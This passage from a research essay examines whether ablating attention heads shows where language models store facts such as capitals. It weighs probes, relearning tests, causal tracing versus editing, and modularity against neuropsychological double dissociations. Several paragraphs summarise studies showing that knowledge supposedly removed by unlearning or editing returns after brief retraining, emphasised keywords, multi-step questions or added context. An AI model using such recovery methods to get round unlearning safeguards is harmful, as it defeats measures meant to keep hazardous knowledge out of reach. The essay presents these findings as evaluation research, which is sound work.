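Heads may hold some content too. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of where a head attends from the effect of the information it retrieves there. They took pairs of CounterFact prompts with different answers and swapped the keys (which help to set the attention weights), the values or both. Swapping only the values made models answer as if they had received the other prompt. So attention supplies content as well as determining which positions it comes from. But a head computes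 its values from the residual stream, and earlier feed-forward layers may have put the content there.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

The table shows the result to expect from each test if only one explanation is true.

| Test | Association gone | Read-out broken | Question not processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "France's capital city is" | Fails | Succeeds if other heads respond to the new wording | May succeed |
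| Reverse: "Paris is the capital of" | Fails, unless the model stores each direction separately | May succeed | May succeed |
| Multiple choice | Chance | Often above chance | Depends on the wording |
| Other facts about France | Succeeds | Succeeds if other heads read them | Succeeds if the model can process those questions |
| Fact supplied in the prompt | Succeeds | Usually succeeds | Fails |
| Probe on the hidden state at "France" | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
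| Retraining on other capitals | Paris stays lost | Paris returns | Paris returns, often with other answers to similar questions |

Intact models also fail some of these tests, so each test needs a baseline. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer two direct and two reverse questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately.

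Rewording the questions made no significant difference, but GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question was direct and only 74% when it was reversed. In multiple choice, reverse questions were generally no harder than direct ones, so a model can recognise an answer that it fails to produce. A failure on "Paris is the capital of" may therefore have a cause other than the ablation.

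Calderon and colleagues also let the models reason before answering. In models trained to reason, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with at most 20% of those that were not encoded. The same test would be worth running on an ablated model. However, they define encoding entirely by the model's behaviour, so a model could be counted as encoding a fact that it only guessed from the passage, or as not encoding a fact that is in its weights.

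The test that supplies the fact needs several facts in the prompt, such as the capitals of France, Italy and Spain. With only one, the model could copy the city without processing the question. The test can also fail for an unrelated reason if the ablated heads retrieve text from the prompt, like those Gema and colleagues studied.

### Finding Paris at the token "France"

Suppose a researcher zeroes ten heads in layers 18 to 24 of a 32-layer model, at the last token only, and the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" falls from 0.90 to 0.02.

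The researcher then trains a probe, a linear map from the hidden state at a country's token in layer 15 to the vector for its capital in the model's output matrix. After training on 80 countries, the probe picks the right capital for 17 of 20 others, including Paris for France.

A layer 15 probe that works on the intact model will also work after the researcher ablates heads in layer 18 and above, because those heads can't affect layer 15 and the hidden state there is exactly the same with and without them. The probe's success shows that the information needed to name Paris was available before the heads acted, but it doesn't test whether the knowledge survived the ablation.

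Testing the probe on new countries is essential because the hidden state at "France" identifies France, so a probe tested on its training countries could succeed by memorising the pairs itself. The researcher should also train a probe on the word vectors that enter the first layer. If this second probe does as well, the feed-forward layers may not have supplied the association.

A probe in layer 25 at the last token, "is", finds the right capital for 16 of the 20 countries in the intact model but for only one in the ablated model, so the answer no longer reaches that token in a form that the probe can read. When the prompt lists three capitals, the ablated model gives Paris a probability of 0.93, so it can still process the question and produce the word. The best explanation is that the ablation disrupts how the model reads out the answer.

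Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid training a probe. They copy the altered model's hidden states into the intact model, one layer at a time, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls. They compare this fall with the one caused by hidden states from a model that never saw the fact:

erasure at a layer = (fall with the altered model's states) / (fall with the never-trained model's states)

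A value of 0 means the intact model can still recover the fact from the altered model's hidden states, and 1 means those states are no more useful than the never-trained model's. An ablation experiment on capitals has no never-trained model, but hidden states from prompts about another country could serve as a rough substitute.

A failed probe is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a successful probe is that it remains. Probes read activations, and a fact can remain in the weights without showing up in the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models altered with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs hidden states, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the information.

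### Relearning and teaching from scratch

If a little training restores the answer, the association was probably still there, though Deeb and Roger object that the number of training steps is hard to interpret by itself, because nobody knows how many the model would need if the fact were truly gone. They therefore retrained the model on some of the lost facts and tested it on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. With 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, they recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning on knowledge from pretraining. This held for every unlearning method they tried that had done little damage to other knowledge.

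The same design works for head ablation. The researcher keeps the selected heads at zero, retrains the rest of the model on ten capitals, and tests it on ten others. If the model can name Cairo again even though the retraining never mentioned Egypt, the association must have survived outside the ablated heads, and retraining must have given the model another way to reach it. If those heads held the only copy, learning that Rome is the capital of Italy should not help the model recall Egypt's capital.

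For comparison, the researcher can teach the ablated model the capitals of invented countries. If the model needs two examples to relearn Paris and forty to learn an invented capital, some trace of the old association probably remained. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, use a better control for unlearning. They give the same retraining to a model that never saw the facts and subtract its gains from the unlearned model's.

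The researcher also has to track unrelated facts during retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a case in which retraining partly repaired a badly damaged model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. If sports facts improve as much as capitals do, retraining has probably repaired general damage.

Recent work on unlearning suggests that lost facts can often return. Song and colleagues audited 398 unlearned models by reading words from their middle and later layers. In 85% of them, names linked to the supposedly forgotten facts were easier to find than in a model that had never learned those facts. Models in which these names were easier to find recovered more knowledge after retraining, but the measure couldn't predict which facts would return. Training a model to score well on the audit improved its score, but more knowledge came back afterwards.

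Lost knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered much of it by emphasising keywords in the prompt, and found that unlearning methods that prevented this tended to damage the model broadly. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that required several steps often recovered more than direct ones. A 2025 survey, *SoK*, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it, and describes complete removal as hard to guarantee. Most of these unlearning methods change weights through training, so the results are only indirect evidence of what switching off heads does.

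### Locating a fact and editing it

The gap between finding a fact and changing it became a prominent issue in 2023, when *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues) tested an assumption behind the editing method ROME. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which layers ROME edits. This technique adds noise to the subject's word vectors so that the model no longer gives the answer, restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

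Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several different layers. Edits did not work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it.

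They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude only that where information flows and where an intervention works best are different questions, not that tracing is wrong. They tested edits to feed-forward layers in two fairly small models.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that where an edit is made matters if it has to hold up when the model is tested with more than a direct question. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to associate 16 or 64 athletes with different sports. Some edits were limited to the feed-forward layers that look up an athlete's sport. Others targeted components that causal tracing had picked out for their effect on the output, a method the researchers expected to favour the extraction step.

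They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the lost knowledge when causal tracing had guided the edits, compared with about 20% when the edits were to the look-up layers. After the tracing-guided edits, probes trained on unedited athletes could still find the original sport in the early layers almost every time. Edits to the look-up layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. But the relearning test distinguished the methods only on the sports task, because retraining on CounterFact restored hardly anything regardless of where the edit was made.

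These results suggest that changing how a model extracts a fact can leave the fact within reach. Head ablation often does just that.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) extended the argument of Hase and colleagues to attention heads. They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best predicted whether an answer was true. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads mostly did not. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well, as did five of the 24 single heads they tried.

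The result doesn't directly undermine ablation, because it concerns truthfulness rather than a stored fact, and because these edits add a contribution while ablation removes one. But it does mean that editing certain heads until the model outputs Lyon as the capital of France isn't enough to show that those heads store capitals.

### Heads that bring back the old answer

Edits can also fail in a way that involves particular attention heads. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (ACL 2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one in certain contexts. For example, after an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but it answers Biden if the same prompt is preceded by "Is Joe Biden the President of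 the U.S.?"

They tested seven editing methods on three models with 8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before each prompt they placed a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that contained it. In the Llama model, on a version of CounterFact, the methods succeeded on at least 94.9% of plain prompts. The old answer came back in these shares of cases:

| Text before the prompt | Old answer returned |
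|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 35–73% |
| Repetition | 31–68% |
| Question | 29–40% |

Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so these figures probably overstate how common the problem is.

To find the cause, they converted each head's output at the last token into probabilities over the vocabulary, then zeroed the heads that gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In the Llama model edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across all three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points. So the heads help bring back the old answer, but more than half of its probability remains without them.

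They found something similar after unlearning. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, they removed the 10% of directions in certain heads' output matrices that contributed most to the supposedly forgotten answer. The answer's probability fell from 54.0% to 29.0%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the original knowledge. The editing results could instead arise because the heads copy the old answer from the added text, which is always about that answer and usually names it. Putting a question about Barack Obama before the prompt would help to decide between these explanations. If the edited model then answered "Obama" as often as it had answered "Biden", copying would be enough to explain the effect.

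### What a successful ablation justifies

A successful ablation supports the claim that the ablated heads are needed to state the tested facts in response to the tested prompts. The model may still recognise the facts, state them in response to other prompts, or recover them after a little training.

The researcher would need several further results to claim that these heads store the facts. The ablated model should also fail on paraphrased, reversed and multiple-choice questions that the intact model can answer, but it should still answer correctly when the prompt supplies the facts. A probe tested on new subjects should find the answer in the heads' output but not in their input. Retraining the rest of the model on some of the lost facts should not restore the others. Finally, rewriting the heads' weights to link France to Lyon should change the answer in all these tests, while an equally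 well-optimised edit to comparable heads should not.

The capitals in Pythia 12B come closest to showing that the knowledge is gone, because Elhelo and Geva found the links between countries and capitals by analysing the heads' weights before ablating anything. But that analysis multiplies each head's matrices by the model's word vectors, so the vector for "France" may already contain the information about Paris, as in the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues. In that case, the heads would hold a general rule for extracting capitals, and ablating them would stop the model from naming Paris without removing the association between France and Paris.

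## What the contrast shows about modularity

People use the word "module" for at least four different things, and a specificity contrast can support some claims of modularity but has no bearing on others. Suppose that ablating a few heads stops a model from naming capitals but leaves its recall of athletes' sports intact. It would be natural to conclude that those heads are a module for capitals. Bair and colleagues draw a similar conclusion when they treat the heads they associate with mathematics, code, rhyming and swearing as evidence of a "modular organization" in transformers.

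### Four senses of modularity

Calling a part a module usually means that it is specialised, contributing to one kind of task and little else. The contrast tests this directly, but only for the facts in the experiment. A head that links countries to capitals and also copies names will look specialised if the experiment compares capitals only with sports, and Elhelo and Geva found many heads that work in more than one category.

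In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups whose members interact strongly, while the groups interact only weakly. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer.

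Take a set of heads A for capitals and a set B for sports. If they are nearly independent, removing A should hardly affect sports and removing B should hardly affect capitals. The losses should also add up, so that for either set of facts

I(A, B) = Loss(A ∪ B) − Loss(A) − Loss(B)

is close to zero. An ordinary contrast measures only the effects of removing A. (All heads read from and write to the same residual stream, but that doesn't settle the matter, because near-independence depends on how strongly parts interact and not on whether they can.)

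In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor treated informational encapsulation as the most important property of a module, meaning that the module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, even to someone who has just measured both. An encapsulated head for capitals would keep raising the score of Paris even if the prompt included the news that France had moved its capital to Lyon. Ablation can't test for encapsulation, because the test requires changing the prompt and measuring the head's output. Some subject heads do seem partly encapsulated. One raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is about his country.

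In network science, a module is a group of nodes with more links among themselves than chance would produce. Newman and Girvan's measure of this is

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

where m is the number of links in the network, L_c the number inside group c, and d_c the number of link ends that belong to its members. Two groups with ten internal links each and one link between them score 0.45, and a grouping no better than chance scores 0. The contrast reveals nothing about this kind of structure. Twenty heads that each write the capital separately could produce the same loss as twenty heads that pass it from one to the next.

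### Rival explanations of a selective loss

Even when the claim is only about specialised function, it can be wrong to infer a module for the related facts from their loss and the survival of unrelated facts. The related facts may have been more fragile, for instance because the two sets had unequal baselines.

Another possibility is that the heads respond to a phrase that all the related prompts share, so the loss has little to do with landmarks. A loss that affects one relation however the prompts are worded is more interesting, but it still isn't the loss of a topic. Heads that retrieve the capital of any country perform an operation, and without them the model may still answer questions about France's currency, rivers and kings as accurately as before.

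The unrelated facts may also survive because of self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the ablated ones. If the heads in set A contribute equally to recalling facts about landmarks and sports, but a dormant set B can take over for sports, then removing A impairs only the recall of landmarks, even though A is not specific to them. Removing B alone has no effect because B is inactive while A is intact.

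Finally, there may be no sharp boundaries between areas of knowledge. Related facts may depend on overlapping sets of heads, with the overlap shrinking gradually as the facts become less alike.

### Damage that fades with distance

A toy model shows how hard it is to tell a module from an ablation effect that declines gradually with semantic distance. Suppose that ablating the selected heads removes a share e^(−d) of the language model's recall of a fact, where d is the fact's semantic distance from the centre of the target facts. If the heads instead formed a module with a boundary at distance 1.5, ablation would remove 90% of recall inside the boundary and 5% outside it. The examples and their distances are invented.

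| Distance | Example | Gradual decline | Module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Where another Paris landmark is | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | Where a landmark in Lyon is | 61% | 90% |
| 1.0 | Where a landmark in Japan is | 37% | 90% |
| 2.0 | Where a company has its headquarters | 14% | 5% |
| 3.0 | Which sport an athlete plays | 5% | 5% |

Testing only Paris landmarks and athletes gives a contrast of about 85 percentage points in both cases. Distinguishing the cases requires testing facts that fall between those two topics.

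A smooth curve doesn't rule out boundaries, though. Suppose that every ablation has a sharp boundary but that its distance b varies between experiments, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A fact at distance d then falls inside the boundary in a share

P(b > d) = e^(−d)

of the experiments, so if facts inside the boundary lose everything and those outside lose nothing, the average loss follows exactly the same curve as the gradual decline. The individual losses differ, however. At distance 1, a gradual decline costs each fact about 37% of its recall, whereas sharp boundaries destroy 37% of the facts completely and leave the rest alone. Researchers should therefore plot the loss on each fact as well as the average at each distance.

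Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, by making gradual damage look sharply bounded. Suppose that every right answer leads its main rival by 4 logits and that ablation reduces this lead by 10e^(−d) for a fact at distance d. The model gets a fact wrong when the reduction exceeds 4 logits, which happens at any distance below 0.92. Accuracy is therefore zero below that distance and 100% above it, even though the damage declines smoothly. Measuring the size of the lead would show this decline.

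*PreUnlearn* found a decline after unlearning that looks more like the gradual curve. But the study had only three layers of facts, so it could easily have missed a boundary.

### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have struggled with similar inferences for decades. In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four patients who had survived a herpes simplex infection of the brain. One of them, JBR, could identify 90% of pictures of inanimate objects but only 6% of pictures of living things. This is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. It could mean that the brain handles living things separately, but critics pointed out that pictures of animals may be harder to identify because animals are often less familiar and look more alike.

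Neuropsychologists usually answer this by looking for patients with the reverse problem, who do worse with objects than with living things. Such patients are rarer, but they exist. The two kinds of patient together form a double dissociation. If living things were simply harder, general damage should never make objects harder instead.

Shallice set out the logic in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). If both tasks draw on one shared resource and patients differ only in how much of it they have left, the patient with more should do at least as well on both tasks. So if one patient is better at the first task and the other is better at the second, a single resource can't explain the results. A different worst task for each patient isn't enough to rule out a single resource, because the two tasks may respond differently to mild and severe damage.

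For attention heads, the equivalent is a crossed design with two sets of heads and two sets of facts. The researcher ranks heads once for capitals and once for sports, removes equally many from each ranking, and tests both sets of held-out facts each time. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Average probability of the right answer | Capitals | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.75 |
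| Without the heads for capitals | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Without the heads for sports | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Write A for the heads for capitals and B for the heads for sports. The pattern to look for is

Loss_A(capitals) > Loss_B(capitals) and Loss_B(sports) > Loss_A(sports)

Each inequality compares two ablations on the same facts with the same baseline. For single facts, no order-preserving change of scale can reverse either inequality, so the two sets of facts don't need equal baselines, unlike in a single contrast. The pattern also rules out that removing one set of heads just does more general damage, because removing that set would then do more harm to both kinds of fact. It also doesn't fit the simple backup explanation, in which removing B alone does nothing.

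A double dissociation does not rule out prompt format or gradual decline as the explanation. If all the questions about capitals use one phrase and all the questions about sports use another, two sets of heads that respond to those phrases will produce a perfect double dissociation. In the toy model, with capitals at position 0 and sports at position 3, each subject loses only 5% when the heads centred on the other are removed. A fact halfway between them loses 22% either way, and the model has no boundary between the two subjects. Shallice listed this sort of continuum among the systems that can produce double dissociations without containing modules.

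### How undivided networks can produce the same pattern

Simulated brain damage makes the objection concrete. Warrington and Shallice had suggested that people recognise living things mainly by their appearance and objects mainly by their use. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a network on that idea:

1. They had volunteers mark the visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. Definitions of living things contained 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one, and definitions of nonliving things contained 1.4.
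2. They gave the network 60 units for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge, along with units for names and pictures. Each of ten living and ten nonliving things had a pattern of active units that matched the ratios in the definitions. No units belonged to living things as such.
3. They trained the network to produce the name from the picture and the picture from the name.
4. They then damaged the visual or the functional units. Visual damage mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and functional damage mainly impaired knowledge of nonliving things.

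In Farah and McClelland's model, damaging the visual units also impaired *functional* knowledge of living things, because the few functional units for an animal relied on support from its many visual units. The model can therefore explain the same loss in patients without a separate store of knowledge about animals, although the loss had looked like evidence for one.

Their network does have two parts, as the double dissociation suggests, but those parts don't correspond to the categories that the damage seems to separate. McClelland (1994) makes this point about real patients: damage may seem to separate categories when the brain organises knowledge by modality, such as vision. In a language model, heads that appear to specialise in landmarks might instead specialise in place names, or in subjects whose names take several tokens. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen produced category-specific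 impairments in a network that placed similar types of feature near each other but gave categories no location. Even widespread damage could produce these impairments, depending on how strongly the features of each category were correlated.

One patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words and only 13% of abstract ones. David Plaut reproduced this pattern in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a network that turns written words into meanings. The network uses two sets of connections for every word. Feed-forward connections carry activity from the letters to the units for meaning, and recurrent connections then let those units correct one another until their activity settles. *Commentary on Thomas*, a reply to an article on developmental disorders, explains why damage to the two sets has different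 effects. Concrete words have more semantic features, so they get more support from the recurrent connections and depend less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impairs abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impairs concrete words more.

Plaut's network also showed that random damage to the same set of connections could cause either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that many apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve. They found some in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. Random sets of heads can also produce double dissociations. Some of Huang's random sets in GPT-2 small hurt copying more than arithmetic, and others did the reverse. A researcher who picked one extreme set of each kind would have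 a double dissociation but no reason to believe in separate mechanisms. Each of the two selected sets therefore has to show a larger difference between the tasks, in the expected direction, than the random sets do.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested lesions on a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, and removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding digits, that the games use differently, so a neuroscientist who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken. The 6502 is highly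 modular, with separate parts for arithmetic and for storing numbers, but its modules don't correspond to games. Jonas and Kording doubted that the game-specific effects would carry over to other games, which can be tested.

### What double dissociations are still good for

These counterexamples show that a double dissociation is not enough to establish separate modules, though it still has some value as evidence. *Commentary on Thomas* objects to choosing two categories of material, finding a double dissociation between them and concluding that each has its own module. Chater likewise denies that double dissociation can reliably reveal cognitive structure "as an abstract principle", but he accepts that particular deficits can challenge particular models. For instance, some patients can read whole words but not invented ones, which is difficult to explain with certain networks.

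Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) used networks that model two parts of spelling to defend drawing on data from damaged systems, even when the models have no clear internal boundaries. Bullinaria and Chater had meanwhile found that some double dissociations in small networks disappear in larger ones, where no single unit matters much. A language model with a thousand heads is a large network, but its size doesn't rule out this effect when an experiment removes five strong heads, because those heads matter individually.

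It helps to ask how much more likely the result is under one explanation than another:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | module) / P(result | rival)

In the toy model, a module and a gradual decline both predict a loss of about 90% near the target and 5% far away. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the contrast doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, however large it is or how small its p-value. A test at distance 1 could change the odds a great deal, because a module predicts a loss of 90% there and a gradual decline predicts 37%.

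### Heads for mathematics and features for China

Bair and colleagues use "modular" to mean specialised in function, and several of their results support the claim that the heads are modular in this sense. Heads found with one test also matter for another, and this holds in both directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads found with plain arithmetic lowered scores on GSM8K's word problems by 37.2 points and scores on four general benchmarks by only 0.16. Removing heads found with one programming test lowered scores on a second by 15.9 points. The Donkey Kong transistors would probably not carry over to a second test in this way.

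They also report that the heads are "necessary, but not sufficient". In preliminary experiments, they kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, and the model did badly. They conclude that the heads aren't a self-contained circuit and that essential processing happens elsewhere. This counts against the idea of a mathematics module that does the whole job by itself, but hardly against specialised function. The task-specific heads could have a specialised job and still fail alone, because a model without its universal heads may be unable to answer anything.

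Their evidence about near-independence is less complete. The main results give the loss on each set's own task and on the general benchmarks, but a crossed design also needs the loss on code when the mathematics heads are removed, and on mathematics when the code heads are removed. The figures give mixed support to their suggestion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, perhaps because extra capacity leaves room for specialisation. In the Qwen family, removing five mathematics heads lowered performance by 31.7 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, 60.5 in the 7-billion and 23.3 in the 14-billion.

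Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim about factual knowledge, but their modules consist of sparse-autoencoder features. They ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is" through Gemma 2 2B and linked features in neighbouring layers when their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After dropping features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, they treated each connected group as a candidate module. These groups are close to modules in the network-science sense, except that the links are correlations and may not carry any information from one feature to the next.

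Ablating the group for China changed the model's top answers from Beijing to capitals such as Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The prompts about China's capital and currency produced the same top group. Deng and colleagues also suppressed the group for one country while amplifying the group for another. This produced the second country's answer 96% of the time, with prompts worded differently from those used to find the groups. Changing the country and the relation together worked 90% of the time. For verbs, where the relations included synonyms and past tenses, changing both worked only 19% of the time.

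They then tested how ablating groups from each task affected accuracy on all three. Before ablation, the model scored 100% on every task. The scores exclude questions about the same concept and relation as the ablated groups.

| Groups ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb forms | 73% | 64% | 63% |

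The country groups look very specific, since ablating them didn't harm other country facts at all. But ablating the verb groups lowered scores by 27 points on country facts and 37 on other questions about verbs, which looks more like general damage.

There are reasons to be careful even with the country groups. Deng and colleagues chose them partly by hand, picking those whose ablation changed the answers in the expected way, so we would expect the chosen groups to behave like modules. The comparison doesn't include ablating an equal number of random features, and accuracy that starts at 100% can stay high even when the correct answer loses much of its probability. The tests covered only ten countries and three relations. The groups also span many layers, and a single feature of the residual stream can come from many heads and feed-forward layers, so a module made of features doesn't imply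 a module made of heads.

### Artificial aphasia

Two studies from 2026 use tests taken directly from neuropsychology. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases with missing grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little that makes sense.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for attention heads whose removal makes a model produce text resembling aphasic speech. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and on examples of broken model output. For each model, task and type of aphasia, they removed each head individually, ranked the heads by how aphasic the classifier rated the resulting answer, and then removed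 increasing numbers of heads together until the classifier's probability passed 0.5. They then restored any heads whose removal wasn't needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, with sets of 1 to 578 heads. With 101 heads removed, Llama-2-13B-chat told the story of Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

If a type of aphasia had its own module, removing the heads found with the Cinderella task should also produce that aphasia in the sandwich task. The researchers could compare nine pairs of head sets across four models. Seven pairs shared heads, and five of these shared 2.4 to 5.5 times as many as expected by chance. But removing only the shared heads never produced the intended impairment on either task. Removing both sets together produced it on both tasks in one of the nine pairs, and usually reduced the text to gibberish.

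The failure of the shared heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search puts heads back until restoring any other head would take the probability to 0.5 or below, so a subset that lacks many of the heads will almost inevitably fail. The overlap is also uncertain, because 55 of the 76 shared heads in Llama-2-13B-chat had tied scores in the rankings for both tasks, and tied heads stayed in layer order, so the search tended to add the same ones each time. Only one of the 18 sets in these pairs worked on both tasks by itself, which is a more informative result.

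The heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia aren't distinct either. Across 13 pairs of sets for the same model and task, the two types shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. A head whose removal made an answer look more like Broca's aphasia usually made it look more like Wernicke's too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. On new prompts, removing the sets for these two types produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The damage was still broad. With any of the 54 successful sets removed, models typically got 4 of 15 short language questions right instead of 8.5, and the probability of the right answer on two general-knowledge tests fell by more than half. The paper claims to have isolated language functions to discrete circuits, but its results fit better with general damage that the search tuned to look like a particular disorder on one prompt.

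The same study added a single direction, calculated from the transcripts, to the residual stream of intact models. This produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while removing heads from the same models produced it in 1 of 139. So a model may represent a distinction consistently without having a separate set of heads for it.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed part or all of one weight matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters, without searching for particular disorders. They then used another model to check more than 112,000 outputs for symptoms. Damage to attention and feed-forward layers had reliably different effects. Feed-forward damage produced more text that was unclear, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage affected fluency and sound-like errors relatively more.

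This resembles a very weak double dissociation between the two kinds of component. Text with unclear meaning was only 2.2 percentage points more common than average after feed-forward damage, and both kinds of damage produced every category of symptom. Grammatical symptoms were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while the fluency and sound-like symptoms peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the model. These are differences of degree, as in Plaut's network, where each pathway contributes to every word.

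Roll and colleagues also found that damaged models break down differently from people. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human texts. In an expert-labelled sample, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people and only three in models. None of the 255 model texts matched a classical type of aphasia, while 50 of the 306 human texts did. A classifier that must sort every text into one of five categories, as in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, can hide such differences.

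### What would make a modular reading stronger

Evidence that a set of heads is necessary would mean more if the heads were also shown to be sufficient in some sense. Keeping five heads and removing the other thousand is too harsh a test, because it destroys the model's ability to process any prompt. A fairer test leaves the early layers and all feed-forward layers intact and mean-ablates only the unselected heads in later layers. If the selected heads are enough to extract capitals, capitals should survive and sports should fail, the reverse of the pattern expected when the selected heads are ablated. Activation patching from a prompt about France to one about Japan also tests sufficiency.

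Removing the heads for capitals should impair recall of capitals in questions, unfinished sentences, multiple choice and other languages. It shouldn't impair recall of sports facts, even in the wording used to find the heads. The researcher must remove the same heads each time, because a new search for each prompt can find a different set whose removal affects only that prompt, as the aphasia results show.

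Low overlap between the heads for capitals and those for sports would support separate functions, but it needs to be compared with two baselines. The first is the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets share |A|·|B|/N heads on average, which is 0.3 for two sets of 20 from GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. If both sets come from the same 250 heads in the middle layers, the average is 1.6, but they still share none about 18% of the time, so an empty overlap is weak evidence by itself. The second baseline is the overlap between two rankings for the same kind of fact, each based on half of the capitals. If rankings were as unstable as the one Bair and colleagues got from 100 trials, overlap would be low between any two tasks, and even between two rankings for the same task.

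A sharp boundary is the hardest result to obtain. The researcher has to fix the distances between facts before the ablation, include many facts at intermediate distances, and measure each answer's lead over its rivals instead of accuracy. For national capitals, the useful comparisons are with closely related facts, such as a country's largest city, its former capital, the capitals of its provinces, and its currency. If recall of national capitals collapsed while recall of provincial capitals hardly changed, across many countries and several wordings, the result would be very hard to explain as a gradual decline with distance.
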